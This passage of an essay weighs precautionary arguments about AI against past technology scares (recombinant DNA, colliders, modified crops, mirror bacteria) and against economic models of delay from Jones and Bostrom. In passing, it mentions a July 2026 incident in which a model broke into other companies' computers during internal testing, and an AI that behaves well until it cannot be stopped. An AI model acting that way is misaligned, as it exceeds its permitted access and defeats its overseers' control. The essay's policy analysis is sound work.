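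Gardiner's conditions are principled because each helps to explain why someone could reasonably decide without knowing the probabilities. The vaccine case does not meet them, since the catastrophe is not realistic and people care a good deal about what they would give up. But opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s could sincerely have believed that their case met every condition. Many thought the country could save energy or use other sources without giving up much. They underestimated what they were giving up, and the conditions could not have corrected that mistake, because anyone applying them has to supply the facts.

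AI meets the conditions for only some measures. A company that spends an extra month testing a model gives up little, whereas a permanent ban on more capable models would give up any cures that only those models could find. A supporter of the ban has to argue that no possible gain could compensate for extinction. Some philosophers do argue that certain losses are beyond compensation. But people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits every day, so it is not obvious that a small enough risk to everyone should be treated differently.

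Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. He says Gardiner's rule covers cases in which the precaution requires very little sacrifice and is certain to prevent the catastrophe. Most other decision rules would lead to the same choice in those cases. In real disputes, the precaution requires a large sacrifice and may fail, as a pause on AI in only one country might.

### Steel's proportionality

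Steel thinks most versions of the precautionary principle are either trivial or incoherent. Turner and Hartzell illustrate triviality with a company that takes no precautions but still complies with the Rio Declaration, as long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason. A rule against every possible catastrophe is incoherent because it also forbids the remedies it calls for.

Steel's solution is to adjust the parts of the principle to fit one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the rule that uncertainty must not justify inaction against a serious threat. A decision-maker then chooses a safety target and looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice, meaning that the principle does not also recommend against the precaution it calls for. Among the precautions that pass this test, the decision-maker should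 choose the cheapest, a requirement Steel calls efficiency.

Suppose the target is to avoid human extinction. If a bare possibility counts as enough evidence, the principle requires banning the vaccine, but it also rules out the ban, because going without the vaccine might end in extinction too. The standard of evidence therefore has to be high enough to avoid such contradictions, and the imaginary danger from the vaccine doesn't meet that standard. Manson's objection is thus the reason for requiring evidence, and it helps determine how much. This justifies a threshold better than choosing one in a million because it is a round number.

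Many opponents of nuclear power would also have struggled to pass Steel's test. If the goal is to avoid energy sources that could kill thousands of people, a ban on reactors that leads utilities to burn more coal is inconsistent, because the same principle counts against coal at least as strongly. Opponents who wanted to replace reactors with wind power or lower consumption could have avoided this inconsistency, but they would still have had to show that no cheaper measure, such as better containment buildings, would meet the goal. They could still have objected to nuclear power, but the test might have led some of them to demand safer reactors instead of bans.

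For AI, the result of the test depends on the measure. Rules that make developers test their models and report incidents pass easily, because nobody has a believable account of how such rules would end humanity. A ban in one country is harder to defend if it might let a more reckless developer abroad take the lead. If the evidence for that danger is as strong as the evidence for the danger of building, the ban fails the same test. Raising the standard of evidence further might exclude both dangers, and then uncertainty would again be an excuse for doing nothing. The only remaining option is to estimate which danger is greater, which means returning to expected loss.

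Alan Randall would accept weaker evidence of a threat when the remedy is likely to produce more evidence about it. Tests and incident reports produce such evidence, but a pause does so only if researchers use the time well. Randall's condition keeps the principle from covering every technology indefinitely, because an inexpensive inquiry into a baseless fear should end soon, without evidence of a threat.

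### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

These repairs all assume that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is at best neutral and perhaps a reason for care. The economist Tyler Cowen argues nearly the opposite in a March 2023 essay, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He says Americans have been living in a bubble "outside of history", with physical safety at home and no truly radical technological change, and that AI will end this. Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what would follow the printing press or fossil fuels when they were new, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He considers extinction a distant possibility, but says the same of every other future anyone can describe, and concludes that we should "take the plunge".

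Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in his title is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". He could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible readings and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Cowen may mean that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so we should assume the risk is low until someone gives a strong reason to think otherwise. But alien starships have never killed anyone either, and that would not be reassuring if one appeared. Like Buterin, Alexander also points to a different precedent, in which more intelligent human species replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, though his count simplifies the complicated human family tree.

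Or Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or long dead, and if there are 100 such stories, each seems to have a 1 percent chance. That reasoning would let people make a danger seem negligible by inventing more harmless stories. The stories are not equally likely, and some are much more detailed than others.

Finally, Cowen might think that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. It did, but nobody had studied the question yet. He says people should make their best guess instead, and his own is a 33 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. Michael Lind (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the pandemic in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. He argues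 that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats from AI, because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defense. This is a fair warning against a single rule for everything called AI, but it is less convincing about a model that breaks into other companies' computers before it has any use.

Alexander wins most of this exchange, but he makes a similar mistake when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Total uncertainty doesn't justify any particular probability. He is treating "true" and "false" as equally likely only because there are two of them, which is like assuming that the 100 stories in the starship example are equally likely.

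He also leaves Cowen's best point mostly unanswered. Cowen observes that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together, so people who argue about the future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism. If so, persuasive stories of doom are weak evidence and should be discounted, but that doesn't justify starting with a very low estimate of the risk or discounting evidence from experiments or incidents.

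Cowen's argument would also approve any radical technology, because its developers could always say that nobody can foresee its effects and treat that as a reason to proceed. The argument has much the same flaw as the catastrophe principle, which would forbid every such technology. Both ignore how strong the evidence is in the particular case.

Others think uncertainty is a reason for caution. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* argues that greater uncertainty widens the scope for harm, which matters most when a system could not recover. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* says that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That seems right about beliefs, but uncertainty should still make decisions more cautious. Accepting a chance of an enormous loss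 makes sense only for someone confident that the chance is very low, and someone who has no idea how likely the loss is can hardly have that confidence.

Cowen had also written that our decentralized society exists so that we could take the plunge. Alexander calls this nonsense, because American society is superbly designed for "strangling innovation". He jokes that it has finally met a problem that only obstructionists, overactive regulators and people who hate everything new can solve. The joke is slightly uncomfortable for supporters of building first. They can explain why their argument applies only to AI, but some of their allies would happily extend it to reactors and apartment blocks.

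## How the argument sorts other feared technologies

Technologies that people have already feared can show how widely the exception argument would apply. Since the 1970s, scientists and other critics have warned that recombinant DNA, particle colliders, genetically modified crops and mirror bacteria might each do irreversible damage worldwide. These cases are a harder test than an imaginary vaccine, because the people who raised the alarm could describe what might go wrong and many were experts in the field.

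### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into the bacterium *E. coli*. Ordinary strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so colleagues worried that an escaped strain might carry cancer genes from person to person. Others feared that someone would accidentally make a common microbe poisonous or resistant to antibiotics.

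Berg put off his experiment, and in April 1974 he met a small group of scientists at MIT to discuss the danger. In July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to pause until an international conference could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but all those doing open research observed it. The Soviet government was then setting up a secret program to use the new methods in biological weapons, and no agreement among academics could have stopped it.

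In February 1975, about 150 scientists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting contentious and grueling. The participants replaced the pause with graded precautions. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) advised researchers to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work required sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. The statement advised against doing a few experiments at all. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules binding on the American scientists it funded.

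Nobody at Asilomar could reliably estimate the danger, but researchers could test it safely. In one experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Other researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

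The pause lasted about seven months, and the strict rules that followed it lasted a few years. In 1978 the rules forced a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene to work in a British military laboratory with tighter containment, where it cloned a rat gene by mistake. But a rival company, Genentech, avoided the rules by building the gene from chemicals, and its insulin was on sale by 1983. The precaution probably delayed some useful research without stopping any important line of it.

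It is doubtful that the feared harm amounted to ruin, because even an epidemic of infectious cancer would probably have left people able to ban the research that caused it. The better justification for the pause was option value. Waiting meant giving up little, and scientists knew what they wanted to find out and could do so without releasing anything.

### Colliders and the chance that an argument is wrong

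A particle collider smashes beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before a new collider started up on Long Island, readers of a science magazine asked whether it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. Physicists took the possibility of strangelets more seriously. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched, and eventually the whole planet, into more strangelets. The black-hole fear returned when CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider.

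If only the kind of harm mattered, particle colliders would be a clearer exception than AI. The feared loss was total, and physicists could describe the mechanism in equations, although it required several unproved assumptions. They went ahead because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concludes that such collisions can't be dangerous, since the stars and planets are still there.

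The cosmic-ray argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If black holes of the dangerous kind existed, these stars would not have lasted as long as astronomers know they have.

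According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke in a talk at Oxford of probabilities below 10^−40. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

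A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance if it is flawed. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

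Flaws of this kind are common enough to matter. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would behave, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An influential analysis of strangelets put the danger from the Long Island collider below one in 500 million per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would mean about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in it.

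The safety case for that collider also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the machine had run for five years. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues then applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted more analysis before the collider ran.

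This seems too strict. Even if the safety argument were flawed, a catastrophe would still require black holes to form, fail to evaporate, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. Giddings and Mangano had also given three arguments, each designed to hold if the previous one failed. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. Arguments about the same physics are never fully independent, but several of them are much better than one very precise calculation.

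The general point is still correct, and it affects any attempt to ignore risks below a fixed probability. A single calculation can hardly show that a technology's risk is below one in a million, however low its result. The point also applies to very high estimates, since someone who is 99.99 percent sure that AI will kill everyone must be almost certain of having made no mistake. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 5 percent.

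The collider reviews took some physicists' time and delayed almost nothing. Courts dismissed the lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, and its physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

### Modified crops as a ruin risk

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that precaution should override everything else only when harm can spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin. They intend this test to pick out very few technologies, and they leave all other risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They don't object to vaccines, because they see no way for a vaccine's harm to spread that far.

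Their reasoning resembles the argument about repeated bets. Someone who takes a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin once can justify taking it again, and after about 6,900 such risks, ruin is more likely than not. They go further by treating the harm of ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any real chance of it.

They consider nuclear power acceptable in small amounts because its dangers are well studied and mostly local, though they would apply the principle if reactors became numerous enough to threaten a whole system. In their view, genetically modified crops fail the test outright, because pollen carries the new genes into wild plants and nobody can remove them. In traditional farming, a bad variety dies out in the places that try it. But companies can spread an engineered variety across continents within a few years, and by 2014 almost 90 percent of American corn was genetically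 modified.

Plant geneticists usually reply that this line between breeding and engineering is in the wrong place. Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation and kept the useful mutants, a method that changes far more genes, and less predictably, than inserting one. Genes also move between species naturally. In 2015, researchers found that cultivated sweet potatoes contain working genes from a soil bacterium. Taleb and colleagues had already answered such examples by saying that natural transfers survived many generations of selection before they became common.

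Their best remaining argument is the speed and scale of planting, but it applies to conventional crops as well. In 1970 most American corn shared a trait that breeders had introduced by ordinary methods, and a fungus that attacked plants with the trait destroyed about 15 percent of the national crop. The danger from growing one variety everywhere was real, but farmers recovered by planting different seed.

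The test also leaves largely unexplained how the harm would become ruin. A gene can spread irreversibly without doing irreversible harm, as can a published file. In 2010 ecologists who surveyed roadsides in North Dakota found modified canola growing wild in many places, so the prediction about spread was right. But corn can barely reproduce without farmers, and nobody has given a convincing account of how an inserted gene would starve or poison humanity. Manson's objection also applies here, because banning the crops might worsen harvests and so contribute to a collapse. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine deceitful and compare it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. They argue that hunger comes largely from bad policy and that people can get vitamins in other ways. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the chance of ruin without the crops is zero.

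The evidence since then has been mostly reassuring. In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe to eat than others. It compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten such foods since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where they mostly had not, and found no difference that the foods would explain. But it also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent.

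Taleb and colleagues argue that a clean record proves little, since surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. They are right about the statistics, because thirty harvests without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The case for the crops therefore depends more on the results of research into specific ways they might do harm than on the absence of disaster.

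The precautions have had serious downsides. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. An early form of golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, was ready in 2000. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay. Their estimate assumes that people would have eaten the rice and that it would have worked as intended. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, but in 2024 a court there, in line with the Wingspread rule, stopped farmers from growing it until the government could prove it safe.

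### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" parts and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, because everything would have to change at once, but scientists might one day build one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that these bacteria might evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants, because immune defenses recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body normally destroys them.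 It might fail to destroy mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Outdoors, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Some common bacteria can live on simple nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, so mirror versions of those bacteria could live on them too.

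The worst case is a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Adamala and colleagues give no probability for this but say they cannot rule it out. They doubt that anyone could reverse it, since mirror antibiotics might protect some patients but could not protect forests and oceans.

Their mechanism has gaps, because nobody has seen a mirror bacterium survive outdoors, but experiments support parts of it. For example, mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. Think Global Health notes that some of the scientists had spent years working toward mirror life and that most of the group were skeptical of the danger at first, which makes their warning more credible. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, cites a 1992 letter to *Science* that had already made the point about immunity.

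Scientists would give up little by not building a mirror organism. Mirror molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell, and Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue without new restrictions. They want funders to refuse any project that aims to create a mirror organism, and governments to prevent a few key steps, such as making a complete mirror genome. They recommend this "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would be safe. Like Wingspread, this puts the burden of proof on the builder, but it covers one kind of organism instead of every activity.

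They also have time. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology 10 to 30 years away, and a guest on 80,000 Hours mentioned a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

Meetings took up most of 2025. At one, at the National Academies (2026), participants discussed whether research on mirror molecules could gradually lead to living mirror cells. ECOticias reports that in March 2026 the United Nations secretary-general's scientific advisers called for a global forum to decide where the limits should be. The first firm decision came on July 20, when the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. The policy does not forbid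 privately funded work, and doing so would require further legislation.

No government had passed a law against mirror life by September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research now. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend starting early on laws and treaties because they take so long.

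The scientists who warned about mirror life had asked for a narrow prohibition, but the American policy made it a small part of a broad one. The policy also bars funding for many experiments that could make ordinary germs more dangerous, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the country's main society of microbiologists as saying that this will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Huxiu reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

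### Which technologies meet the conditions

| | Recombinant DNA | Colliders | Modified crops | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the feared harm irreversible and global? | Possibly, but probably survivable | Yes, and total | The spread was, but ruin was doubtful | Yes |
| Was there a mechanism? | Yes, but untested | Yes, with several unproved assumptions | For the spread, but not for ruin | Yes, and partly tested |
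| What did experts estimate? | No reliable figure | At most one in 500 million a year | No figure for ruin, and most thought the food safe | No figure, but many thought wide harm plausible |
| What precaution did people take? | A seven-month pause, then graded containment | Safety reviews | Strict approval rules and some bans | A call not to build and an American funding ban |
| What did it cost? | Some delay | Very little | A great deal, especially in poor countries | Very little so far |
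| What did people learn? | The danger was much smaller than feared | Dense stars are evidence of safety | Genes spread, but the food seems safe | Too early to say |

Of the four, only mirror bacteria clearly qualify for an exception today, if an exception requires both a credible, irrecoverable loss and a mechanism that has survived expert criticism. Few technologies meet these conditions, but AI is not the only one that can. More would have met them at the start of each scare. In 1999, for example, a careful person who had not yet heard the cosmic-ray argument might have wanted to delay the Long Island collider. It makes sense to respond to such an alarm with a quick inquiry first, and to prohibit the technology only if the danger still looks real afterwards.

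Mirror life is also an easier case than AI because it offers small benefits, nobody is known to be building it, and its critics can describe the danger step by step. Frontier AI may threaten a comparable loss, but more than a billion people use AI, and the route from today's models to extinction is still conjecture. Someone who supports the ban on mirror life accepts that a prohibition can be reasonable before any harm occurs, but can still doubt that prohibiting AI would be worth the lost benefits.

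The conditions can exaggerate a danger or miss one. A test based mainly on spread, like that of Taleb and colleagues, puts genetically modified crops in the same class as threats that could end the world. Requiring a mechanism for the harm prevents that mistake but would have missed CFCs, because nobody explained how they could damage the ozone layer until 1974. No test that depends on describing a danger can catch one that nobody has thought of, so a mechanism requirement works best alongside continued monitoring.

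Only the precautions on recombinant DNA were both restrictive and quick to end once evidence arrived. The scientists who had asked for the pause wanted to do the research themselves, so they had good reason to test the danger and lift the rules. European voters noticed little loss from going without modified crops, and organized groups campaigned to keep the restrictions. In December 2025, European negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for some plants made with newer gene-editing methods, more than thirty years after the first modified crop went on sale. The American policy on dangerous biology requires officials to review it at least every four years, which may help, although a review doesn't automatically end the policy.

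### A history written by survivors

A catastrophe that ended civilization would leave no historians, so any historical record people can read will lack one. This limits what build-first writers can conclude from the point, which they often make, that earlier fears of disaster did not come true. If 1,000 civilizations each tried ten technologies, and each technology had a 10 percent chance of destroying the civilization that tried it, about 350 would survive. Their historians could all write that people had always feared new inventions and that none had ever ended the world, just as historians could in a civilization whose inventions were all harmless.

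Philosophers disagree about how much survivors should discount such a record, but some evidence avoids the problem. If collisions could destroy stars, astronomers on Earth could survive to notice that distant stars were missing. Disasters that fall short of ruin also leave people alive to report them. Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate of a rare catastrophe against the smaller, more frequent accidents it implies. If technologies often came close to ending civilization, one of them would probably have killed a tenth of humanity by accident, and people would remember it.

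None has, which is reassuring about technologies whose accidents range from small to large, such as dams and chemical plants, but less so about an AI system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Even so, the number and severity of incidents like the one in July 2026 are better evidence of how dangerous AI is than a list of old inventions that people were wrong to fear.

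## The costs and dangers of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease. If advanced AI would produce cures, each year of delay would let people die who could have been saved, and those deaths are as irreversible as any that AI might cause. Delay may also leave humanity exposed for longer to pandemics and nuclear war, or let a less careful developer reach superintelligence first. Sunstein's complaint that precautions create risks therefore applies to a pause on AI as much as to a limit on arsenic. Several economists and a philosopher have tried to compare these harms with the safety that a delay might bring, and their answers range from launching immediately to never launching.

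### A break-even rule

Suppose a year's delay loses 1 percent of the value at stake. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. For example, lowering that chance from 10 percent to 8 percent would justify the delay, but lowering it only to 9.5 percent would not.

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now and *p*′ the chance if they wait a year. Let *c* be the share of the value that the delay costs, and *d* the chance that some other catastrophe strikes during the wait. Delay pays when

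(1 − *d*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*′) > 1 − *p*.

When all these numbers are small, this condition is close to *p* − *p*′ > *c* + *d*. When the chance of catastrophe is high, a smaller reduction in it is enough to justify delay. If that chance is about 50 percent, cutting it by half a percentage point justifies a delay that gives up 1 percent of the benefits, because there was only an even chance of enjoying them anyway.

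The size of *c* depends on whose lives count. About 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of everyone alive. If AI would have saved them all, a year's delay loses about 0.8 percent of the lives at stake, and if it would have saved a tenth of them, about 0.08 percent. For someone who counts future generations, *c* is close to zero. If humanity could last another billion years, a year's delay gives up a billionth of the total.

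That person should still worry about *d*, because another catastrophe would also destroy the whole future. On this view, waiting makes sense as long as each year of delay reduces the danger from AI by more than that year's danger from everything else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses essentially this condition. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

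### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using AI makes people 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, and society has to decide when to stop using it.

The answer depends on how much people value a year of life compared with what they consume in a year. For an average American, Jones puts these at about $250,000 and $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the risk multiplied by this ratio. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, society should go ahead at first, because 6 times 1 percent is less than 10 percent. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they value life more highly relative to another dollar, and they should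 stop when it reaches 10.

How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the risk-aversion number *γ*. If *γ* is 1, as with logarithmic utility, society should use AI for 40 years. People would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If *γ* is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start, because 2 percent times 6 is more than 10 percent.

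In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth would justify so little risk because, with *γ* at 2, an average American already has six sevenths of all the well-being that consumption could ever provide. Unlimited wealth would add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would supply much of that anyway. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The model discounts the future, so the added years count for less than the early ones, but they still raise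 total well-being by about a third.

Without life extension, people who care more about the future accept less risk. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited wealth, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. That is hard to believe as moral advice. It follows from adding up years of life without giving weight to whether anyone is left to live them if the gamble fails. Jones acknowledges a related problem. His model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

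His second model also offers only a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. A society facing a 4 percent risk, below the 4.9 percent cutoff, might still do better to wait, since another year of research might halve the risk. Jones himself says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses, and after a later correction to the code, pausing was best in some cases.

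Growiec and Prettner (2026) similarly conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner with realistic risk aversion who cannot reduce the risk of extinction to zero may prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at every job, despite the wealth it would create. That changes only if more consumption can raise well-being without limit. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

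### Timing for people alive today

Nick Bostrom makes the most direct case against long delays. His count of possible future lives makes extinction look especially bad, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) he considers only people who already exist. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and argues that it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

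People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, with accidents and other causes still killing people. Launching it immediately would therefore increase life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since (1 − *x*) × 1,400 would then exceed 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, that threshold would be 33 percent.

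These figures compare launching now with never launching. When waiting can make the technology safer, delay is often the best choice. The figures below come from a fuller table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Chance of catastrophe now | Best delay if the risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
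| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If safety improves very slowly, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. The longest delays make sense between these extremes. The best choice also depends on how much people value future years. With a 50 percent risk that never falls, someone who values every future year equally should launch at once, but someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year should never launch.

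In the model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the death rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people die late in life, and only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies in a given year. The model therefore assumes about three times as many deaths in the coming year as will actually occur, which makes a short delay look far too costly. With the real death rate, and allowing for the aging of people now alive, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year is about ten years instead of eight months.

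A more elaborate version divides the wait into the time before developers can build such a system and the time after. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and get its help. He therefore wants developers to move quickly toward the capability and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the risk is 20 percent, developers should skip those five years if they could, then pause for about 16 months.

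That result depends on a guess that the risk falls at an annual rate of 5 percent before the system exists and 70 percent in the first months afterwards. It also assumes that developers can safely hold a finished system while they study it. The July 2026 incident, which began during internal testing, is a reason to doubt this.

When Bostrom adds safety tests to his analysis, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule based on test results, with an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and raise the risk slightly. In both scenarios, people are better off on average because the launch decision depends on the test results.

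People alive today also have conflicting interests. A healthy ten-year-old can wait twenty years for a safer launch, but a 75-year-old with heart disease probably can't. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives their interests extra weight should favor an earlier launch. But he recognizes that many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake.

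Critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* object to the exercise itself. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counts the paper as an argument for it. On the forum LessWrong, one reader predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery metaphor as a vague argument for speed, despite its disclaimers. A commenter, evidently Bostrom, replied that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. That seems reasonable, because most people care a great deal about those now alive but don't think they are the only people who matter.

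### Whether standing still is safe

A society that stops developing technology still faces danger from what it already has, such as nuclear weapons and virus laboratories. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call this state risk and distinguish it from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. They argue that faster progress can make humanity safer by shortening the time it spends exposed to state risk.

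In their simplest model there is only state risk. Let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the yearly risk at that level and *Ȧ* the speed of progress. The total risk a society accumulates is

∫ *δ*(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*,

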